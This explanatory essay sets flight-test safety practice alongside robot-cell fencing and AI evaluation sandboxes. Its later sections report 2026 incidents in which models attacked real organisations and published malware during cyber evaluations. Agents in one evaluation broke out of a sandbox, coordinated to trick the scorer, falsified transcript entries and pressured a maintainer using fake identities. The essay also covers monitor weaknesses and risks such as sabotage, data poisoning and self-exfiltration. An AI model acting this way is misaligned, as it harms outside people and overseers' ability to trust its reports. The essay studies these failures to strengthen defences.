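Engineers start by measuring how the aircraft vibrates. They support it softly, so that it can move almost as freely as in flight, and shake it at different frequencies. Sensors record the frequencies at which the wings, tail and fuselage vibrate most strongly. Engineers use these measurements to correct the computer model that predicts vibration in flight.

Next, teams test the aircraft's systems, first separately and then together. Boom Supersonic's *From Taxi to Takeoff* explains how the company did this with the XB-1, a small aircraft it built to prepare for a supersonic airliner. In 2021 the team used an electrically driven hydraulic pump to move the flight controls without running the engines. To test the landing gear, they suspended the aircraft in a hangar so the wheels could retract. For engine runs, teams anchor the aircraft to the ground.

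Each test needs a limit. In Boom's example, a hydraulic system must supply 3,000 pounds per square inch, give or take 100. Engineers find the most demanding use, perhaps moving the controls back and forth at a range of frequencies, and check that the pressure stays above 2,900.

They also check that the pilot and control room receive the right warnings. The speaker in the Flight Test Safety Committee talk heard from the crew of a large bomber that its flaps and other systems responded incorrectly on its first flight, but no warning light came on. One of the main electrical supply lines had failed, and its warning light drew power from the same line. The speaker has found no document to confirm this account.

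Taxi tests come next. At low speed, the pilot tries the steering and brakes and may rate the difficulty of staying on the centreline from 1 to 10. In high-speed tests, the pilot accelerates almost to take-off speed and then brakes. These runs can reveal faults that do not appear when the aircraft is stationary. On one new fighter, the nose wheel shook violently from side to side. The designers had used landing gear from an older aircraft, but the set they took from storage lacked modifications that had fixed the same problem on that aircraft.

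A taxi test can also reveal a fault that the team then explains away. One large bomber drifted left while braking from high speed during a taxi test, and the team thought the pilot had braked inadequately. When it drifted left again after its first flight, they blamed uneven brakes. It drifted a third time after its second flight, and the team finally discovered that the automatic crosswind correction was working backwards. Strictly, the bomber had not passed its taxi test, because nobody had confirmed the first explanation.

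### When the YF-16's taxi test became a flight

The team saw signs of trouble with the YF-16's roll control before Phil Oestricher's unplanned take-off in January 1974, according to the Flight Test Safety Committee talk.

The YF-16's control stick barely moved, but it measured how hard the pilot pushed, and a computer converted that force into a rate of roll. Engineers had chosen the strength of the response in a simulator with a stationary cockpit. Test pilots then tried the settings in an NT-33, a jet modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. Some found the roll response much too strong, and one pilot began rocking the aircraft from side to side just before landing. To avoid delaying the programme, management kept the settings for the taxi test and planned to reconsider them before the first flight if a problem appeared.

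This plan relied on the aircraft staying on the ground. The runway also made the problem worse, because the wheels held the aircraft level while the computer moved the control surfaces further and further to achieve the roll Oestricher had commanded. Once the wheels lifted, the aircraft responded to all of that movement immediately. Engineers later cut the roll response by more than half.

No chase aircraft was ready to accompany Oestricher because nobody expected him to fly. The speaker recommends preparing for a high-speed taxi test as thoroughly as for a first flight, and says this test is probably the most dangerous part of flight testing. The speaker gives no accident rates to support that ranking, but thorough preparation makes sense because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. An aircraft that slows by 3 m/s every second needs about 190 m to stop from 65 knots and 750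 m from 130 knots. If too little runway remains, taking off may be safer than braking.

### Who decides that an aircraft is ready

Before the first flight, the project holds a readiness review, a formal meeting that decides whether the aircraft may fly. Flight Test & Safety Consultants' *Flight Readiness Review (FRR)* (2012) is a template for one. The members examine ten subjects, including the design, the aircraft, the crew, the measuring equipment, the taxi tests and the plan for envelope expansion. They give each a colour:

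- Green means that the team has completed the tasks and is ready to proceed.
- Yellow means that some or all tasks remain, but the team expects to finish them before the first flight.
- Red means that the team does not expect to finish in time. The project may then postpone the flight, attempt less on it, or both.

These colours measure progress rather than danger. A hazardous test can be green once every task is complete, so the template separately requires managers at the appropriate level to accept each risk. Yellow also depends on a forecast, so a team can change red to yellow by promising to finish sooner. The chair therefore needs to check those items again just before the flight.

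In the template, the company's senior vice president for product engineering is normally the chair, and the project engineer is co-chair. The other members include the flight test manager, the test pilot, a flight test engineer, the head of the workshop, and staff responsible for quality and tracking changes to the aircraft. They know the aircraft well, but nearly all of them work for the organisation that wants it to fly. AI developers have a similar arrangement when their own leaders decide whether staff may use a new model.

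The Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Operational Guidance* (2017) recommends two further checks. An executive board of experienced people should decide whether to go ahead with the riskier tests, and an independent safety officer should be able to stop testing. This officer reports to upper management, and so is independent of the test team but not of the company. Regulators can provide a more independent check. New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority has to accept the test plan for a new design, and it issues the aircraft's experimental certificate and the test pilot's approval, but it still depends on the applicant for much of the technical evidence.

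### Slow and low, then faster and higher

The X-59 is a NASA research aircraft that Lockheed Martin designed and built to fly faster than sound without a loud sonic boom. It first flew on 28 October 2025. AIN's *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary* (2026) reports that the flight lasted 67 minutes and reached 12,000 feet and 230 mph. The pilot left the landing gear down throughout, which FlightGlobal describes as typical for an experimental aircraft's first flight.

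Flying slowly limits the forces on an untested structure, because aerodynamic forces grow with the square of speed. Leaving the landing gear down avoids the risk that it will jam when the pilot tries to lower it again. Even a low flight must leave the pilot enough height to deal with a fault or eject. The Flight Test Safety Committee talk mentions a test pilot who climbed more steeply than expected on a large prototype's first flight, and later joked that the aim was to reach ejection height as fast as possible.

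For the X-59's second flight, on 20 March 2026, the team planned to go from 200 to 220 knots and from 12,000 to 20,000 feet. At the same air density, this 10% increase in speed would raise the aerodynamic forces by 21%. Aviation Week reports that the team also wanted to study how air entered the top-mounted engine at different flight angles. A warning light came on during the climb, and the pilot landed early. Investigators found that incorrectly installed instrumentation had caused a false warning. The aircraft flew again on 26 March.

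The pilot and team could not know during the flight that the warning was false. In AVweb's *NASA X-59 Second Flight Ends Early After In-Flight Warning*, a NASA manager calls the landing "the right decision". Landing early delayed the programme by only six days, a small setback compared with ignoring a real fault.

Tech Times' *NASA X-59 Supersonic Flight Imminent as Congress Moves to Lift 53-Year Ban* (2026) reports that the X-59 made 15 flights below the speed of sound before the attempt to exceed it. NASA's *Supersonic!* (2026) dates the first supersonic flight to 5 June. Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’* (2026) reports that the aircraft reached its intended cruising height and speed, 1.4 times the speed of sound, a week later.

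| Date | Speed | Height |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025, first flight | 230 mph | 12,000 ft |
| By 4 June 2026, after 15 flights | Mach 0.95 | 43,000 ft |
| 5 June 2026 | Above Mach 1 | – |
| 12 June 2026 | Mach 1.4 | 55,000 ft |
| By 30 October 2026, after more than 40 flights | Mach 1.53 | Above 56,000 ft |

The X-59 took seven months to reach the speed of sound, then only a week to reach Mach 1.4. Almost five of the seven months passed between the first and second flights, so the early flying was less gradual than the dates suggest. Small steps still make sense near Mach 1, because shock waves form on parts of the aircraft and can quickly change its balance and the effect of its controls.

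*NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 Supersonic Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) reports that NASA owned the aircraft by November 2026 and that the project was moving towards tests of its sound. AIN adds that the team plans to continue envelope expansion in the coming months, so these stages overlap.

Boom's XB-1 followed a similar path with fewer flights. It first flew on 22 March 2024, reaching 238 knots (about 274 mph) and 7,120 feet. The pilot retracted the landing gear for the first time on the second flight, in August. On 28 January 2025, on its 12th flight, the XB-1 reached Mach 1.12. Boom retired it after the 13th flight, in February. These flights showed that the design could fly faster than sound, but a production aircraft would need tests across a far wider range of weights, altitudes and failures.

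### How a team decides whether to take the next step

The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand advises teams to start from a part of the envelope they know to be safe and, where possible, to predict the result of each test before flying it. The plan should state how closely the measurement must match the prediction and what result will end the test. The team may also need to pause and analyse the data before continuing.

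Flutter is one reason to widen the tested range in steps. It is a vibration, often of a wing, that draws energy from the passing air. As a wing bends and twists, its angle to the air changes, and so does its lift. When the changing lift pushes the wing in the direction it is already moving, it adds energy to the vibration. At low speed, the vibration loses energy faster than it gains it, so it dies away. Above the flutter speed, it grows and can tear the wing off within seconds.

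To test for flutter, engineers shake the wing in flight with a small device or a quick movement of the controls, then measure how fast the vibration fades. For light damping, the size of the vibration after n cycles is approximately:

A_n = A_0 × e^(−2πζn)

Here A_0 is the initial size and ζ is the damping ratio. If a wingtip's vibration shrinks from 10 mm to 2.9 mm over five cycles, the damping ratio is ln(10/2.9) divided by 10π, or 3.9%. The vibration would stay the same size if the ratio were zero and grow if it were negative.

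In a hypothetical test of a small jet, the team will stop if the damping ratio falls below 3% or differs from the prediction by more than 10%. The New Zealand authority's examples also include the 10% figure.

| Speed | Predicted damping ratio | Measured damping ratio | Difference from prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 knots | 5.0% | 5.1% | +2% |
| 300 knots | 5.3% | 5.2% | −2% |
| 350 knots | 5.2% | 4.8% | −8% |
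| 400 knots | 4.7% | 3.9% | −17% |
| 450 knots | 3.8% | Not flown | – |

At 400 knots the wing's damping is still above the 3% minimum, but it is too far from the predicted value, so the team ends the test. If that minimum had been the only limit, the team might have continued to 450 knots, where the model predicts 3.8% damping.

The measurements suggest that flutter will begin below the roughly 570 knots predicted by the model. From one test speed to the next, the damping ratio changed by +0.1, −0.4 and −0.9 percentage points. If this pattern continues, the ratio will fall by another 1.4 points, to 2.5%, at 450 knots and reach zero, where flutter begins, at about 510 knots. At 550 knots it would be −1.8%, and the vibration of a wing oscillating five times a second would triple in size every two seconds.

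The reviewers now have to explain the difference before anyone flies faster. The engineers might correct the model and continue in steps of 10 knots, or add weights that change how the wing vibrates. They could also lower the aircraft's maximum speed. If they want the flutter speed to be at least 15% above the maximum speed, the new estimate allows a maximum of about 440 knots instead of 500.

In real measurements, turbulence can easily shift a damping estimate by more than 10%, so the team would repeat the 400-knot test before drawing conclusions. Some kinds of flutter also begin so abruptly that a curve fitted to earlier points gives little warning. Small steps help because the pilot may be able to slow down before a growing vibration breaks something.

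The Flight Test Safety Committee guidance distinguishes a planned review of interim results, which it calls a control gate, from an emergency meeting of the safety board after an unexpected event. A control gate gives the team time to compare data with predictions even when nothing seems wrong. During the flight, anyone on the team should be able to stop a test, using words that everyone understands the same way. For example, "abort" might end one test point, while "terminate" might destroy an uncrewed vehicle.

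A large bomber's first take-off shows how an abort call can fail. According to the Flight Test Safety Committee talk, someone in a control room saw the telemetry failing and said "abort" once over the radio. The crew did not hear it. The chase pilot did, but only asked, "did somebody say abort?" The bomber took off and then lost radio contact because an antenna was disconnected. The chase pilot should have repeated the order clearly, even if the crew might have judged it too late to stop.

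### What goes wrong on first flights

The Flight Test Safety Committee talk draws on stories from veteran pilots and engineers at Northrop Grumman, Lockheed, NASA and elsewhere. The speaker concludes that teams should expect trouble with landing gear and telemetry. Manufacturing debris also commonly causes problems, mainly fuel and electrical faults. These are memorable incidents that people chose to share, with no count of uneventful first flights, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

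Several faults appeared just as the aircraft left the ground. On one large prototype, a switch that detected lift-off changed the telemetry to a more powerful transmitter, which short-circuited against the aircraft's structure, and the control room received no telemetry for the rest of the flight. A flight test engineer admitted that the team had not tested the changeover enough. The bomber's radio and the YF-16's engine nozzle also changed settings at lift-off. Automatic changeovers like these need their own tests, because an aircraft can work in both settings and still fail while switching between them.

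Landing gear can fail in a similar way. One bomber's wheel brakes came on automatically when the pilot raised the gear, and released only once the gear had fully retracted. On the first flight the gear stopped partway. The pilot lowered it and the indicators showed it was safe, but the brakes were still on. The tyres burst on landing and caught fire. Hangar tests may not reveal such problems, because the gear moves without the force of the passing air.

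One speaker advises pilots who plan to retract the landing gear to do so early in the flight, while they have time and fuel to solve a problem. A team testing a fighter prepared alternative tests in case its gear did not retract. When the gear failed to retract, the pilot lowered it again and could still collect useful data.

For uncrewed aircraft, the speaker favours first flying the same radios and control computers on a crewed aircraft. In one project's trials, telemetry cut out at the start of the take-off run and returned halfway down the runway. The team could not find the cause but decided not to abort if it happened again. It happened again on the uncrewed aircraft, which flew successfully. Without the earlier trials, the team might have aborted the take-off over a harmless interruption or ignored a serious one.

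Teams also rehearse failures in the control room. The speaker once prepared responses to 43 possible faults on a missile, then realised that every response led to one of four actions: let it continue, make it circle, bring it home or destroy it. A real fault may not match any that was rehearsed, but the operator still has to choose one of those actions.

### Why changes call for new tests

Boom Supersonic describes ground tests as mandatory both for new aircraft and for existing ones after a significant structural modification. A modification can change how unmodified parts behave. Flutter, for example, often begins when airflow brings a wing's bending and twisting frequencies together. Suppose a wing bends at 5 cycles a second and twists at 8. If new equipment raises the wing's rotational inertia by 20% without changing its stiffness, the twisting frequency falls to 8/√1.2, or about 7.3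 cycles a second. This is closer to the bending frequency, so the old flutter tests no longer establish a safe speed.

After a change, engineers trace what it could affect and repeat those tests, which does not always mean repeating the whole programme. They can limit the work by keeping trusted parts separate, as they did with the X-62A's safety trips. They also need to prevent unrecorded changes. The Flight Test & Safety Consultants template calls for an "aircraft quarantine" after inspectors have released the aircraft for flight.

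A first flight can change an aircraft's condition. The Flight Test Safety Committee speaker had a friend who spent years building a small amphibious aircraft and made a successful first flight with a factory pilot. On the second take-off, the engine failed and the friend died in the crash. Manufacturing debris had clogged the fuel filter, which nobody had checked after the first flight. The speaker therefore recommends inspecting an aircraft as carefully before its second flight as before its first.

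Teams may also relax their preparations when a test looks familiar. For a fighter prototype's first flight, one team planned a take-off against the normal direction of traffic and put one of its pilots in the control tower to help. Two months later, the team recognised that a second prototype with a different engine called for another first flight and repeated the plan, but did not put a pilot in the tower. The controller mistook the departing chase aircraft for the prototype and cleared a training jet to land towards the prototype, which was about to take off. The training jet had to swerve away.

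### Do reviews give way to the schedule?

A readiness review takes time, and the people who approve a flight may also be held responsible for delays. Critics can fairly object that reviewers will find reasons to approve a flight that management already wants. The decision to keep the YF-16's roll settings is consistent with this objection, since the test pilots had already found and reported the fault.

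In a later accident, on 2 April 2011, a Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed in Roswell, New Mexico, while its crew simulated an engine failure on take-off, killing all four people aboard. US investigators found that the wing stalled near the ground at a smaller angle of attack than Gulfstream had estimated. Gulfstream had not adequately investigated unexpected rolls on two earlier test flights, and it kept trying to meet take-off speeds that were too low. The Flight Test Safety Committee wrote its guidance in response to the investigation, which had criticised Gulfstream's procedures for lacking effective control gates.

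Teams can make some decisions before the pressure to fly is greatest. The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand recommends unambiguous conditions for starting a test, partly to remove the temptation to fly too early. A manager can still override a written limit, but has to do so openly. Under the Flight Test Safety Committee's guidance, the independent safety officer does not need to persuade the programme's managers before refusing to continue. The X-59 landed early because of an unexplained warning, which shows that a prominent project can stop a test, although stopping had few drawbacks in that case.

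These measures work only if reviewers hear about the problems. In another story from the Flight Test Safety Committee talk, a test pilot persuaded a programme manager to withdraw the announced date for a modified fighter's first flight and say that it would fly when the aircraft and team were ready. On the morning of the flight, the pilot asked the control room to suggest one last emergency to rehearse. An engineer proposed overheating avionics (the aircraft's electronic equipment), and the warning for that problem came on shortly after take-off.

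The pilot landed safely and asked how the engineer had known. The same warning had kept appearing in the laboratory the night before, and nobody could find the cause. The engineer had not reported it because "everybody said we had to fly tomorrow". Withdrawing the official date had not removed the pressure to fly. A chair could reduce this risk by asking each engineer, before signing, what went wrong in the latest tests and whether anyone has explained it.

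## Closed test areas and sandboxes, and checking that they are closed

Test teams can limit where a machine acts, as well as limiting what it attempts by widening its envelope in steps. Inside a closed boundary, a machine can run at full speed and make serious mistakes, because nothing that matters is within its reach. Engineers then need to show only that the effects will stay inside, not that the machine will behave well, so the boundary is what they most need to test.

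### Fences, gates and cleared ranges

OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety* distinguishes several spaces around a robot. The maximum space is everywhere the arm and its load can reach. Mechanical stops or safety software reduce this to the restricted space. The operating space is the part the program uses. The safeguarded space, which people keep out of, should enclose the whole restricted space, because a programming error can send the arm anywhere its stops allow.

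The most common boundary is a fence with interlocked gates, according to Occupational Health & Safety (2018). An interlock is a switch that stops the robot when someone opens the gate. Closing the gate should not restart the robot, because a person may still be inside. Someone has to press a separate reset button, ideally from where they can see the whole cell. ISO has separate clauses on restarting and on preventing people from getting trapped in the safeguarded space.

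Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* explains that scanners and light curtains can form the boundary of a robot cell instead of a fence. They stop the robot when someone crosses a line, so the line has to be far enough away that the robot stops before the person reaches it. If a robot takes 0.8 seconds to stop, a person walking at 1.6 m/s will cover about 1.3 m in that time. A light curtain also can't stop a part that flies out of the gripper, whereas a solid fence might.

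Aircraft and missiles travel too far to be fenced in, so test teams clear an area of land or sea, as they do for rocket launches. The size of the area depends on which failures they plan for. Suppose an uncrewed aircraft is flying level at 30 m/s and a height of 120 m when it loses a wing. Ignoring air resistance, it will fall for about 5 seconds and land 150 m ahead. But if it loses only its radio link and flies straight on for an hour, it will travel 108 km. The team therefore needs a way to end the flight. The cleared area then only has to cover the distance the aircraft can travel before the team ends the flight, plus the distance it travels while falling.

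Engineers test a boundary before they rely on it. Under Universal Robots' pre-use checklist, they open a gate while the robot is moving and nobody is inside, then check that the robot stops and stays still after the gate closes. OSHA warns employers not to simply trust the integrator, the company that built the cell, or rely on a visual inspection. It lists guarding that a person could get past without stopping the robot as a possible cause in the case of the worker pinned against a fixed pole. A 35-page ISO annex covers ways to check a cell's design and protective measures.

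### The sandbox as a software boundary

A sandbox is often a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a physical one and has its own files and operating system. The model runs elsewhere and sends commands to the sandbox. Network rules determine which other computers the sandbox can contact. If the model deletes every file inside, staff can discard the virtual machine and start another.

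The boundary of an agent's sandbox needs more openings than a fence around a test area, because commands have to go in, results have to come out, and many tasks need software from elsewhere. Thousands of sandboxes may share the same hardware and services, so developers have to separate agents from each other as well as from the internet. An open network path is harder to notice than an open gate, so staff have to check for open paths by trying to reach outside systems from inside the sandbox.

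Sandboxes are especially important in cybersecurity evaluations, where a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. The target may be a cyber range, a network that simulates real systems. Evaluators often switch off the filters that would block attacks in a released product, to measure the model's full ability. With the filters off, the sandbox's boundary limits what the model can attack.

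In July 2026 three organisations discovered that models had attacked real systems or people during such evaluations. The boundary had failed in a different way each time.

### Anthropic's open sandbox

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. In six runs, which made up three incidents, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The runs used test environments from an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have access, and neither company had noticed.

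In the most serious incident, a fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real one in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data. It recognised that the company was real but continued. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems ran. An internal research model attacked a third organisation, then stopped after concluding that its target was real.

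Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic counted every run in which access was possible but did not report how many sandboxes were actually open, so the rate at which models attack outsiders from an open sandbox cannot be calculated from these figures. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed, which brought the total to seven runs. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of work and found no other case as severe.

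The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. A simple test before each evaluation could have revealed the open connection much earlier. A short program inside the sandbox would try to contact several outside computers, and the evaluation would start only if every attempt failed. Anthropic acknowledges that careful checks of this kind, or live monitoring, would have helped expose the problem sooner.

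Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its later assessment is more critical of the models, because they tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and were willing to risk harm to complete a narrow task. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that it was not a simulation, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Telling a model that its surroundings are simulated can therefore increase the danger if the sandbox is not actually closed.

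### OpenAI's tested sandbox

OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before the evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents got out by using previously unknown flaws in supporting software, so checking that the known paths were closed would not have prevented the escape.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. Because the separation between agents had failed too, one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others.

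METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring software worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI instead says that a primary cause was looking up solutions online. But OpenAI also reports that most of the agents already had the correct flag, which fits METR's explanation better. They continued because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, though OpenAI's version of the scorer did not. METR's evidence is limited because the investigators could not run the main model themselves and relied heavily on AI tools to read about 1,300 very long transcripts.

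The agents' tasks contributed to the problem. OpenAI found that 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks were ones that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

OpenAI also had several chances to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on them. The company's technical report gives the sequence:

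- In late May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but the on-call team advised that they did not need to stop it.
- On 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline. It restarted cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.
- From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
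- On 19 July, OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network, and the next day it connected this to Hugging Face.

If a robot arm turned up outside its fence, engineers would need to repair the fence and find out why it had left before restarting the arm. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found in early July, but the managers responsible did not yet understand that agents were communicating and deliberately seeking ways out.

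OpenAI already had programs that monitor a model's written reasoning but was not running them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is based on a known incident, so the system might do less well on an unfamiliar one.

### Internet access given on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the British government. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and have the same opportunities as a human attacker.

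In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure one of its maintainers. A human reviewer refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases people's vigilance only narrowly prevented it.

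The sandbox separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of it. But it did not protect other people on the internet, who were like people on a test range that nobody had cleared. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It now says that containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

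| Organisation | Condition of the boundary | How staff discovered the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Open by mistake | Review of old transcripts, up to seven months later |
| OpenAI | Closed, but agents got through | Security alert, eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face began |
| AISI | Open to the internet on purpose | Security alert, three days after the first unsanctioned action |

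Checking that each sandbox was closed would have prevented only Anthropic's incidents. OpenAI needed further barriers in case the first one failed, and AISI needed to decide in advance which parts of the internet its agents could use.

### Anthropic's rules and robot-cell practice

On 31 August 2026 Anthropic published rules for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company follows the same rules. In it, Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment.

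| Anthropic's rule | Closest practice in a robot cell |
|---|---|
| Allow no internet access by default, and verify the isolation before every evaluation | Keep people out, and test the gates and sensors before first use and after any change |
| Have the model try to escape under close supervision before the evaluation | Open the gates and move the arm to its limits at low speed |
| Confirm that the task has a solution | Check the program and the workpiece |
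| State the permitted targets, actions and networks in the prompt | Put up signs, mark the floor and write procedures |
| Monitor each run live, and end it if the model goes beyond its permitted scope | Fit interlocks and sensors that stop the robot |

The first rule calls for more frequent checks than robot makers require. This makes sense because a fence usually stays where installers put it, while a small software change can open a network path. When Anthropic reviewed recent evaluations in its own sandboxes, it found various configuration mistakes that models had used, though none had led to harm outside the sandboxes.

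In the supervised trial, Anthropic wants the model first to examine the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then to try to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Robot cell testing has no real equivalent. Engineers may drive an arm to its limits, but they don't ask it to search for a gap in the fence. The trial should have no internet access and should ideally take place inside a second sandbox, since a successful escape could otherwise become an incident.

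Checking that a task has a solution matters more for a model than for a robot. A robot arm that cannot find its workpiece may close its gripper on nothing or stop with an error, but a model may look for another way to succeed. In all three organisations' evaluations, some agents had targets they could not reach or tasks that were or seemed impossible. AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in some runs where the agent had everything it needed, so making every task solvable would not remove the danger.

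A written scope is the weakest of these measures, since it works only if the model follows it. Signs and chain barriers are similar, and OSHA calls them awareness devices and says that employers use them together with other safeguards. But a clear scope takes little effort to write, and none of Anthropic's prompts in the July incidents had limited where the model could look for the flag. Anthropic now wants evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the sandbox turns out to be open and the claim of no access is false.

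The written scope also helps the live monitor. A light curtain can stop a robot regardless of why someone crossed the beam, but the monitor in a cybersecurity evaluation has to distinguish attacks on the permitted target from attacks on anything else. Anthropic therefore requires evaluators to give the monitor the scope. In its own evaluations, the company uses a classifier, a program that sorts actions into permitted and suspicious. If the model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

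Robot practice also has a rule for tests run with the normal safeguards switched off, the situation that led to all three failures. Microsoft requires any task that suspends a robot's safeguards to have its own operating mode, which automatically selects alternative safeguards, or to use other approved protection. In manual reduced-speed mode, for example, a speed cap and an enabling device replace the fence. When evaluators switched off the models' cyber filters, no comparable safeguards came on automatically. Anthropic's monitoring and termination rules provide much of the missing protection.

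It is less clear who should oversee the people who check that test areas are closed. For robots, an employer has to verify the integrator's work, and a government inspector can visit the site. The current US robot standard also has a separate part on the use of robot cells, according to ANSI. Anthropic asks its partners to commit to its rules, but The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* points out that no independent regulator checks whether AI test environments are safe. The evaluators also work under contract to the companies whose models they test. After a failure caused by a misunderstanding between two companies, it would be reasonable for a third party to test the isolation.

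### Whether a sandbox weakens as models improve

Engineers can calculate whether a fence is strong enough from the mass and speed of what might hit it. They know to check it again if they install a heavier robot, but giving the robot a better program does not weaken the fence. How well a sandbox holds a model depends partly on how good the model is at finding flaws, so a new snapshot may escape from a sandbox that held the previous one, even if nobody has changed the sandbox.

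The number of runs also matters. If each run has a probability p of finding a way out, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one escape in n runs is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the chance of an escape in each run is one in 10,000. Over 10,000 runs, the chance of at least one escape is 63%. If a better model raises the chance per run to one in 1,000, an escape is almost certain. OpenAI's evaluation launched tens of thousands of agents, and because they shared discoveries, one agent's success could let many others escape.

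This limits what a supervised trial can prove. If a model fails to escape in 300 trials, evaluators can be 95% confident that its chance of escaping is below about 1% per run. That would still allow up to about 100 escapes in an evaluation of 10,000 runs. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without an escape. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in the trials as in the evaluation, and evaluation awareness could make that assumption false. Anthropic's advice to test at length before a large evaluation is sound, but evaluators still need further protection even if the model never escapes during testing.

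The risk can also grow during a run. Ramesh (2026), in *When the sandbox won't hold*, reports that Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI relied too much on an assessment made at the start. An agent can suddenly reach more systems if it finds a password, whereas a robot arm's reach stays the same throughout a shift. Alabi therefore wants a new assessment whenever an agent's abilities change.

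Better models can also strengthen sandboxes. Anthropic and OpenAI both use their models to search for weaknesses, which staff can fix before an evaluation. However, an agent may need only one missed flaw to escape.

OpenAI therefore argues for several overlapping, independent controls, so that an agent has to defeat all of them. Suppose a sandbox, a network block and a live monitor each fail once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a million attempts. But if a shared weakness disables all three once in 1,000 attempts, they will fail together about once in 1,000 attempts. Most of the benefit comes from making the layers independent, and adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly help.

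In tests after July, Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. But another kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Because it relied on the model's reasoning, this monitor also wrongly concluded that the environment was simulated. A simple record of network traffic would not depend on what the model wrote.

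Monitors also need records that a model cannot alter, as Nadella called for. METR found small falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors and scoring programs use. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, but evaluators can avoid the problem by recording activity outside the sandbox, on a system the agent cannot access.

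The last layer has to act quickly. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In July, its agents exchanged an average of nearly 300 messages and files every half-hour. Anthropic's rule is that the monitor should end the run. This is closer to an interlocked gate, which stops the robot before anyone has worked out why the gate is open. OpenAI plans to make shutdown fully automatic for severe cases.

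## Holding back a new model before its developer uses it

A sandbox limits what a model can reach during training and testing. After testing, developers usually give the model to their own staff, who use it to write code, run experiments and look for security flaws. This internal deployment gives the model access to important systems outside the sandbox. Developers can hold a new model back while they examine it, or give it little access at first and more as they learn how it behaves.

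### A new model inside its developer's systems

An AI company's staff use its best model to build and protect AI models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview wrote code, generated data and helped with model training, security and the safeguards for released products, sometimes with little human involvement. The model had no permission to manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions that concerned Anthropic, so the company could not rely on limited permissions to prevent them.

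Anthropic considered six of these actions in detail:

- Doing deliberately poor work across safety research in general
- Undermining particular pieces of safety research
- Hiding weaknesses in code that a later misaligned model could use
- Corrupting the training data of later models
- Copying itself out of the company and operating independently
- Keeping a copy of itself running inside the company without authorisation

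The first four could harm later models, so the damage might not appear for months. A factory would face a similar problem if it had a newly built robot repair its own fence and program the next robot.

To cause harm in any of these ways, a model has to attempt it and succeed. Anthropic assessed these two conditions separately and rated the overall risk as very low, but higher than for earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that a misaligned model is more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through customers' use. This claim concerns harm that a model causes on its own initiative. Deliberate misuse, such as a request for help with a weapon, is a greater danger after public release, when far more people have access.

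A model that usually behaves well can still be risky for its developer to use internally. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment risk. The company compares it to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on more dangerous climbs. Because the model was usually reliable, staff gave it more access than its predecessors and checked on it less often.

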